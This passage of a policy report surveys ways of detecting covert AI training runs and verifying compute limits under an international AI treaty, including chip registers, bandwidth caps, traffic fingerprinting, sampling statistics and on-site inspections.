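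Epoch AI expects frontier companies to avoid training over the internet because they can afford more efficient data centres. Rahman agrees that the extra expense is unattractive now, but thinks it could become acceptable if rules began to block developers. Developers currently have little reason to scatter their training, since neither the EU nor California requires anyone to register machines. A developer's duty to report a model also does not depend on where it was trained, so scattering the work would only reduce the chance of getting caught.

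### The same traffic, seen from two places

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor detected low-communication training in their small test, but Rahman rates monitoring public internet traffic as almost useless against it. The findings are compatible because the monitors are in different places.

The small test measured a link between two servers that had no reason to exchange much data, so more than 2 GB in an hour was suspicious. Even training that uses very little bandwidth would exceed that limit. Rahman's scattered sites each produce less than 40 Mb/s, which could still amount to up to 18 GB an hour, nine times the limit. In Covenant-72B, each participant's compressed update would be about 2 GB if the original numbers were four bytes long. With a round every 21 minutes, each participant would upload about 5.6 GB an hour, not counting downloads.

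An internet provider sees the same flow among millions of other connections, and 40 Mb/s is within the capacity of the average American home connection, which can receive 310 Mb/s and send 57. Encryption hides the content, so the provider can see only the volume, timing and destination, and the developer can alter the timing and the route without slowing the training. Rahman concludes that the problem seems to favour the evader but calls for more research.

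That comparison makes the evader seem slightly harder to detect than they would be, because it sets a steady flow against the maximum speed of a home connection. At 40 Mb/s around the clock, a site would move about 13 terabytes a month, which would look odd for a household but ordinary for many small businesses. A provider that reported every heavy user would send the regulator more false alarms than it could handle.

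Training runs over the internet also tend to have a central hub. Covenant-72B's participants uploaded their updates to Cloudflare storage and downloaded each other's from there. Decoupled DiLoCo likewise has one program that collects and returns the fragments. Whoever runs the hub could list the other members from its connection records, which is far easier than searching for them among a country's internet users. This only helps an investigator who already knows where the hub is, and a covert developer could place intermediaries between the hub and the other members.

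Even on-site monitoring could miss training at a small site that also serves users, because their traffic could hide it at the site's boundary. Scaled down to 16 H100s, nacicankaya's estimate of user traffic is 48 Mb/s, slightly more than Rahman's figure for training. The destination of the traffic would be useful evidence there, since a service's traffic goes to many users and a training group's goes to a few fixed partners or a hub.

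All of this assumes that an inspector can install a monitor. An unregistered site has none, so the authorities must first find the building.

### What large sites reveal from outside

The largest data centres are the easiest to find. Rahman considers frontier-scale sites impossible to hide, because their construction is visible from satellites and the grid has to supply their power. Performing 10²⁶ operations in 90 days would take about 38,000 H100s, which would draw about 48 megawatts before cooling. A new load of that size needs a substation and usually considerable planning with the grid operator.

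Much smaller sites are harder to detect. The 128-server job, run on H100s, would draw 1.3 megawatts, which is above the EU's 500-kilowatt threshold for energy reporting. A missing report might lead an inspector there, but many ordinary data centres use as much power. A site with 16 H100s draws about 20 kilowatts, a fifty-thousandth of the planned consumption of Meta's Prometheus. Rahman expects neither heat nor electricity use to reveal such a site.

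Satellite images and power records therefore limit how large an undeclared site can be without being noticed. They don't show whether a site is training models or doing other work, so a large undeclared data centre would justify a visit but not an accusation. They would mainly push a determined evader to spread the work across many small sites, where other methods have a better chance of detecting it.

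### Finding the small sites

Rahman rates six countermeasures by how well they would work if governments adopted them. The ratings are one researcher's judgement and do not come from the simulator.

| Countermeasure | Against private evaders | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
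| Memory threshold beside the compute one | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Monitoring by internet providers | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |

None of the six rates above medium against a state. Rahman rejects speed caps because they would work against private developers only if they also severely slowed everyone else's internet connection.

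A *chip register* would record who owns each AI chip and every sale, transfer and scrapping. It suits this problem because a scattered run needs more chips than a concentrated one. But the register would have to be almost complete. Epoch AI put the world's stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. If the register missed 1% of these and one developer managed to gather all the unregistered chips, they could do 10²⁶ FLOP in 19 days at 40% utilisation. Even if it missed only one chip in 100,000, the unregistered chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months.

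*Location checks* would show whether a chip is still where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question, the chip signs an answer with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using servers in several places can narrow this down. A slow reply proves little, since congestion can delay an answer from a nearby chip. The check can therefore confirm that a chip is near its registered address, but it gives only a rough idea of where a missing chip has gone. Rahman argues that if many chips stopped replying at once, that would itself be a warning.

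Chips already in use do not have these mechanisms, and engineers can't add them later unless the chip already has suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls it. The gap will last as long as these older chips remain useful, and Decoupled DiLoCo extends that period by letting old and new chips work on the same run.

Rahman also discusses chips whose licences must be renewed periodically, and chips that can communicate at high speed only with an approved set of neighbours. Rahman expects the second restriction to block the exchanges between sites, but this seems doubtful because low-communication training is designed to avoid high-speed links. The restriction would do more to keep chips from forming a large unregistered cluster in one place.

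Every registration rule so far measures a cluster by its speed alone. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site can stay under the limit and still hold a large model. To close this gap, Rahman proposes a *memory threshold*, which would require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. By the simulator's estimate, this would raise the cost of a covert 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half and require about five times as many sites for an equally good model. It would change little for the newest hardware, because five Rubin GPUs exceed both the memory limit and the speed limit.

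*Whistleblower rewards* score well because spreading work over more sites means more people know about it. Hundreds of locations need buyers, installers and repair staff, and any one of them could report the operation. Rahman models the rewards on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. The rating is low for another state's secret programme because a government can't easily reach or protect insiders there.

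*Purchase records* have no rating of their own, but Rahman considers financial investigation very well suited to the problem, because a private company in a market economy can hardly spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI hardware unnoticed. This argument holds for 10²⁶ FLOP and probably for 10²⁵, where $31 million in orders would have to pass through a few suppliers or a suspicious number of small ones. It is much weaker at the draft treaty's limit, because a university department might spend $1.6 million on GPUs, and an investigator would need some other reason to investigate further.

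*Challenge inspections* are visits at short notice to a suspected site. The United States and Russia made up to 18 a year at each other's nuclear facilities between 2011 and 2022, so rival states can agree to them. Finding one site of a scattered run could expose the rest through its connection logs, its staff or its copy of the model. But a run that tolerates the loss of a group would continue without that site, and its operators would know that someone was looking. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors first identify as much of the network as they can, then visit the suspected sites at the same time.

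## Checking an operator who is not trusted

In an agreement between rival states, a data centre's operator may be working with its own government, so even inspectors who get inside can't rely on its scheduling, traffic or GPU records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some states may see a strategic advantage in cheating, and argues that governments need to be able to check compliance without depending on goodwill.

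Researchers have proposed three kinds of check that do not depend on the operator's records. Inspectors could cap the bandwidth between groups of GPUs, so that the groups can serve models but cannot train a large one together. They could take a fingerprint of all the data that enters or leaves the site and later require the operator to account for it. Or they could sample the traffic between machines inside the site.

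These checks can deter cheating without making it impossible. Cankaya's 2026 working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, assumes that a state would cheat only if it expected to go unnoticed. Such a state would not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught were greater than the expected gain. If that loss were five times the expected gain, a detection chance of just over 20% would be enough.

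### Capping the bandwidth between groups of GPUs

Bandwidth caps rely on the difference in network traffic between training and inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin credit the idea to Kulp and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024 under the name "fixed set". A fixed set is a small group of GPUs that have fast links to one another but can't easily connect to other GPUs at high speed.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor only raised an alert when traffic was too high, but a device on the link could cap the traffic instead. They suggest starting with a limit of 1 to 10 Mb/s between servers and letting the operator argue for a higher one. At 1 MB/s (8 Mb/s), one set of gradients for DeepSeek-R1 would take 15 days to send, whereas a normal training step takes about ten seconds. The limit would have to rise with the size of the group, because they estimate that 72 GPUs already produce 11 Mb/s of token traffic.

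Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* sets out a more detailed version. Lucid develops verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In its design, the operator divides its GPUs into groups just large enough to serve the biggest permitted model. For a model of 6 trillion parameters, each group is one rack of 72 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. A device at the edge of each rack limits its traffic to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. Routers that both sides have approved send each user's request to a rack chosen at random, and the racks can't contact one another directly. Cameras, enclosures and spot checks are meant to stop the operator from adding other connections.

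The cap leaves enough bandwidth for legitimate workloads. Lucid estimates that a busy rack would receive at most about 6 MB/s of text, or 30 to 60 MB/s if users sent many images.

Lucid then estimates how much the design would slow down an operator that secretly trained a model of 60 trillion parameters, ten times the permitted size. That model would take up about 480 TB during training, so sixteen racks would each have to hold a slice of it and pass intermediate results along by pipeline parallelism.

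| Step in Lucid's estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Training speed without the cap | 12,000 tokens a second per rack |
| Data sent between racks for each token | About 1 MB (30 transfers of 32 KB) |
| Bandwidth needed at full speed | About 12 GB/s per rack |
| Slowdown caused by the 125 MB/s cap | 94 times |
| Slowdown if random routing delivers only one transfer in 16 to the right rack | About 1,500 times |
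| Slowdown if the operator can also compress the data fourfold | About 370 times |

Lucid rounds the last figure down to a penalty of at least 350 times, so the operator would need at least 350 times as many GPUs, or 350 times as long, to train the model.

Nobody has tested this figure, since Lucid has not yet built the system or had anyone attack it. Anthropic's AI system Claude produced the analysis. The appendix containing it gives a lower headline figure, at least 100 times, and puts the penalty at 140 times if two unproven techniques both worked. The penalty also falls as the cap rises, to about 35 times at 10 Gb/s. The factor of 16 from random routing holds only if the operator can't choose which racks share a router. Without that factor, the penalty could be as low as 25 times, so Lucid wants inspectors to assign racks to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly.

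The design is much less effective against models that fit in one rack, and Lucid's claims exclude them. By its figures, one rack can train at 2.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second in 8-bit arithmetic. In 40 days it would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per training run without sending any gradients out. Several racks could also train copies of the same model using low-communication methods. At the cap, a rack would need three hours to send one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients. Doing so after every ten-second step would make training about a thousand times slower, but once every 500 steps would make it only about three times slower. The design therefore suits an agreement not to train anything larger than today's biggest models. A treaty with a lower threshold would need smaller groups, a tighter cap or another kind of check.

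These limits would also burden honest operators. Web searches, code execution and other tools would have to run outside the racks, and engineers could not fine-tune or debug models inside them. Each message in a conversation might go to a different rack, which would have to process the whole conversation again. Operators also could not spread the prefill and decode stages of inference over several racks, because the 512-GPU prefill cluster for Ring-2.5-1T would need about 170 Gb/s, while seven racks under the cap could send out only 7 Gb/s in total.

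The operator discloses very little because the devices measure only traffic volume. The traffic can stay encrypted, and the inspector never needs the model or users' data. If neither side trusts the other's device, each can install its own on the same cable.

### Fingerprinting everything that crosses the boundary

A cap limits how much data moves but does not show what the data was. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to make the operator account for all of it. They reason that secret work is of little use until its results leave the building. If the operator can explain everything that left, it has not sent out a secretly trained model by that route.

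The method relies on hashes, which are short codes that a formula computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a different one. In practice, nobody can work out the data from its hash or find other data with the same hash. An inspector who holds the hash can therefore check later whether the operator has handed over the original data, even without having seen that data before.

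The procedure has six steps:

1. Inspectors confirm that every link out of the site runs through a gateway. They place it inside the point where the operator removes the internet encryption, so it handles readable traffic.
2. The gateway overwrites parts of each packet that could carry hidden messages and releases the packets on a fixed schedule.
3. Taps in the gateway compute a hash for each group of packets and send only the hashes to the inspector.
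4. The operator stores the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
5. The inspector later picks some of the hashes, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility. Missing or altered data fails the check outright.
6. Computers in the facility rerun the declared work to see whether it gives the recorded output, then check whether the agreement allowed it.

The operator of a site with 200,000 GPUs would have to store about 6.5 petabytes a day, based on nacicankaya's estimate of 600 Gb/s. Cankaya and colleagues expect this to cost a negligible fraction of what the site costs.

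Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The inspector's chip computes the hashes, but an optical splitter, essentially two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything that chip sends. The operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the chip sent nothing else. The operator's equipment then retransmits the hashes, so that the inspector's chip can't leak information through their timing. A second splitter lets the inspector check that the hashes went through unchanged.

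The gateway can't show everything that ran on the GPUs, because a hidden job might produce a result so small that it is hard to detect on its way out. Cankaya and colleagues therefore want a separate check on how the chips spend their time, such as comparing the declared work with what the hardware could have done.

The check also needs exact repetition, which is difficult because GPUs round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. If the inspector has to tolerate small differences, the operator can hide some information in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. They expect exact repetition to prevent most of this leakage, and note that DeepSeek has published software that makes inference with its V4 model repeatable.

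A commenter on Cankaya's draft objected that a single unrepeatable component in an operator's software would break the check. After Cankaya pointed to DeepSeek, the commenter dropped the objection for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the one before. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready. That order makes sense for engineers, but it leaves a treaty on training runs without its most important check for some time.

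### How many samples are enough

Inspectors can't rerun everything, but they can catch widespread false reporting with a small random sample. If a fraction p of the records is false and the inspector checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose one record in 1,000 is false. Each check then has a 99.9% chance of landing on a true record, and the chance that all 3,200 checks do so is 0.999 to the power of 3,200, or about 4%. That leaves about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This chance does not depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks are as effective at a large data centre as at a small one with the same fraction of false records.

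| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,200 | Over 99.9% | 96% | 27% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Small-scale cheating is harder to catch on any one day, but detection becomes more likely as the checks continue. An operator that falsified 0.01% of its records would have a 73% chance of passing 3,200 checks in one day. If it continued for a month, with the same number of checks each day, its chance of escaping detection would be less than one in 10,000.

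The formula assumes that the inspector picks the records at random after the operator has committed to them, and that a check always exposes a false record. If a check exposed a false record only half the time, 3,200 checks would give an 80% chance of detection, and the inspector would need 6,400 to get back to 96%.

The share of false records is also only a rough guide to the amount of hidden computation, because records can represent different amounts of computing. If they all represented the same amount, and 0.1% of a month's records from 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation were false, the hidden computation would be about 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty bans a run. Sampling can't find a job that left no record, so the inspector also has to account for the chips' time.

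Instead of using the secure facility, the operator could use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving that a computation gave a certain output without revealing the private data that went into it. Cankaya cites a system, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 30 GPUs could produce 3,200 proofs a day. A model 100 times larger would need about 300 GPUs to produce the same number if proving time keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests. Cankaya treats these proofs as a fallback for now, partly because they don't yet reproduce the exact way GPUs round numbers.

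Interpreting a failed check is harder than finding one. A mismatch could come from cheating, a faulty chip or a bug in the inspector's software. At the failure rate Meta reported for its Llama 3 training, a site with 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. The agreement would soon collapse if the inspector treated every anomaly as a violation, but an inspector who got used to dismissing anomalies could miss real cheating.

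Commenters on Cankaya's draft raised this objection most strongly against its plan to have AI agents judge whether customers' use of a model breaks the rules. Such agents would make far more mistakes than a comparison of hashes. Cankaya accepts that the two sides would need trials to learn the normal error rate and an agreed procedure for investigating failures, but has not yet written that procedure. Until someone does, the 96% is only the chance of finding a discrepancy, which would not by itself prove that a state cheated.

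### Sampling traffic inside the data centre

Taps on internal links would record the gradients and other values that pass between machines. These values are specific to one computation, so a sample of them can show whether a declared job ran. The volume is too large to store, so nacicankaya proposes random sampling. A splitter diverts part of the light from an optical fibre without delaying the rest, and the inspector records short samples from links that the operator can't predict.

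Sampling creates a confidentiality problem that boundary fingerprinting avoids. Operators can store everything that crosses the boundary, but not all the traffic between GPUs, and regenerating that traffic exactly is difficult. The taps may therefore have to keep the sampled data itself, so equipment that the inspector relies on would hold fragments of the operator's model or training run.

nacicankaya's cost estimates are modest for a large site. The last column applies them to Colossus 1, a data centre that the company xAI built for about $9.3 billion.

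| Taps on | What they record | Share of the site's cost | Cost at Colossus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary links | All traffic, as hashes | Under 0.01% | About $0.9 million |
| Storage network | Probably all traffic, as hashes | 0.3% to 0.5% | $28 million to $47 million |
| Optical links between GPUs | Random samples | 0.2% to 1.5% | $19 million to $140 million |

The boundary figure is the firmest. It covers about 150 processing chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, enough for 100 times the traffic that nacicankaya expects. The German stock exchange already uses similar equipment. It has 60 devices that copy and timestamp its network traffic, because regulators require complete trading records. But the exchange doesn't have to worry that a hostile government built the devices.

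The internal estimates depend on some untested engineering. A splitter weakens the signal, and nobody has yet shown that the newest links would work reliably with one in realistic conditions. Some existing links use a cheaper kind of fibre, so they would need new transceivers before anyone could tap them.

Copper cables, which carry most of the traffic inside the newest racks, are a bigger obstacle because a monitor can't split their signal. The maker of the rack's switches could add a circuit that copies traffic to the inspector. The other option is to add signal-boosting chips that pass on a copy, but each chip would delay the traffic by about 60 nanoseconds or more. nacicankaya expects either option to be expensive and to take at least a year to reach manufacturing. Both would also make the inspector depend on a manufacturer that may be based in the state under inspection.

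Taps on storage traffic can fill part of the gap, because hashes of that traffic would let an inspector check which data and models the operator had loaded.

Training across several sites also makes checking harder, because gradients then leave the building in volumes too large to store. Cankaya suggests treating each site as an island and randomly sampling the links between them, and expects the next generation of very large clusters to make such training unnecessary. However, Google and Microsoft use several sites for one job, which suggests otherwise.

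### Checks built into the chips

Chips could in principle report on their own work. Some already contain a secure area that can sign a statement about the software the chip is running, because cloud customers want this protection for their own data. Researchers have also proposed memory components that monitor the data passing through them. If the chips' reports were accurate, they would cover traffic inside copper-wired racks and activity at sites too small to justify a gateway.

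The objection is that rival states would have to trust the same chip. Cankaya thinks the field should give this approach much lower priority. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by changing only the impurities in its silicon. This left the layout intact and made the flaw nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A new chip would also take years to design and install, whereas taps can go into existing data centres.

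These objections are strong when the United States and China monitor each other, and weaker for a domestic regulator who can inspect the manufacturer and fine it for lying. Even between rivals, a report from the chip is useful as a second source, because an operator hiding a training run would have to falsify both the report and the network evidence so that they matched.

Cankaya describes a hardware check that does not require trusting the GPU. The inspector fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it under a tight time limit. If the machine answers correctly and fast enough, it can't be holding much else in memory. Clearing a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and clearing its disks would take hours. The method could show that no hidden job was waiting to resume after an inspection, but nobody has yet demonstrated it over a data-centre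 network precisely enough to rule out help from a neighbouring server.

### What each design proves and what it gives away

| Design | What it can show | What a rival learns | What inspectors must check on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth cap | Groups of GPUs can't efficiently train a model much larger than the permitted size | Traffic volumes, or nothing if the device only limits traffic | Size of each group, no extra links, the limiters and routers |
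| Boundary fingerprints | Declared work explains the data that left the site | Hashes, and the results of checks | No other way in or out, the gateway, the secure facility |
| Internal samples | Declared jobs match what the machines exchanged | Results of checks, with some risk that samples leak | All of the above, plus the cabling between machines |
| Chip reports | What software ran on each chip | Whatever the chip is designed to report | The chips' origin and signs of tampering |

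Bandwidth caps are the quickest to install and reveal the least information, but they support only a narrow claim. Boundary fingerprints can be used to check many more rules, including which models the operator may serve, because the inspector can test old records against new criteria. They are also the best value for money of the network taps. Internal samples add the most when a rule concerns training, but they are the least mature and most intrusive of the network checks.

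The operator's secrets are most exposed in the secure facility, which processes readable prompts and model parameters on computers that the inspector trusts. Cankaya proposes putting at least three separate clusters inside it, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party. All the clusters would run the same check, and no result would leave the facility until they agreed. Even a few leaked bits could matter, but the facility might need as few as three racks, so guarding it heavily would be practical.

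### Guards, cameras and inspectors

All of these designs fail if the operator can run a cable around the device. Cankaya's draft lists what the two sides would have to watch continuously: who enters the building and what equipment they touch, the cabling of the taps, the outer perimeter, and any unusual radio or sound signals from the servers. Inspectors would also periodically examine a random selection of optical parts and seals, but would not need to open the GPUs.

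Arms control offers precedents for some of this. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) describes how Soviet inspectors monitored a Hercules plant in Utah under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, while US inspectors did the same in the Soviet Union. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or between two and three per facility. Cankaya has constant monitoring in mind, so AI data centres would need something closer to the missile treaty's arrangement. The Centre expects an AI treaty to need a mix of existing approaches to verification.

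AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan calls for declarations and retrofitted monitoring covering about 99% of the world's AI computing capacity. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* (2026), Friedman objects that both sides would know inspectors can be spies, yet would still have to trust the initial declarations, the inspectors, the rules of evidence and the other side's promise not to use inspections for espionage.

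The criticism is fair when applied to the word "trustless". Splitters and hashes remove the need to trust the other side's chips, but they can't detect an undeclared data centre or settle a dispute about what a failed check means. Friedman also argues that monitoring can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement as the balance of power changes. The same is true of arms-control treaties, which governments have still found useful to verify.

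### Military sites

Military data centres are the hardest case. A state might refuse to let foreign inspectors near them, but exempting them would defeat a strict limit. One exempt site with 5,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold of the draft treaty's ban in six days. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Military data centres are easier to inspect than mobile devices because they stay in one place, but they raise a similar secrecy problem.

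A defence ministry would probably find a bandwidth cap the easiest design to accept. A sealed limiter doesn't have to report anything, whereas even a simple traffic count could show a rival when a military service was busy. Inspectors would have to see the racks and cables when they installed the limiters, and return to check the seals. Fingerprinting would be much harder to agree on, because the ministry would have to feed classified prompts into a facility that contained a rival's computers.

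Nuclear inspectors have dealt with a similar problem on a small scale. CIVET, a system that measures a warhead's radiation, shows them only whether the reading passes, so they never see the classified data. CIVET applies one fixed test, but AI auditors have to rerun a model and interpret what it was doing. If two states capped their military sites and fingerprinted their commercial ones, each would still have to accept that the other could train smaller models in secret.

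### Prototypes and government interest

Engineers have built parts of these systems but not a complete one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that in 2026 the hardware firm Amodo Design used programmable network cards to limit the bandwidth of individual trays within a rack. They also report that Amodo and a second developer, Ulyssean, have built prototypes of physical network taps, Ulyssean in 2025. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their gateway in software but have not yet built it. The simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while a typical boundary link runs at 100 Gb/s. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans packet headers at 100 Gb/s.

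Amodo has graded the engineering work needed for a system of taps and reruns. According to *Fides*, an open-source software test version of such a tap, Amodo judged seven areas to be "not on track" and six not to have started. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that Amodo found good progress on the algorithms for checking work, but not on the security of the facility that reruns it, the safe installation of taps or the physical inspections.

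No government appears to have adopted or piloted any of these systems by December 2026, although a government might not publicise a trial. The closest project is Lucid's testbed, which a government-funded research institute in Europe is hosting on a cluster that runs real workloads. Lucid does not name the institute. The first stage covers two servers with 16 H100s in all, a cluster too small to require registration under the draft treaty.

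In the testbed, secure hardware identifies each server and signs its power readings, the chips report which model they have loaded, and a network device limits traffic and routes requests at random. The project must estimate computation from power use to within 10%, and detect when GPUs are moved without authorisation and when traffic exceeds the approved limit.

The institute will plan its attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and the partners have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. Lucid has allowed 18 months for the project and describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack". Because the operator volunteered, the testbed can show whether the equipment withstands skilled attackers, but not whether a rival state would let anyone install it.
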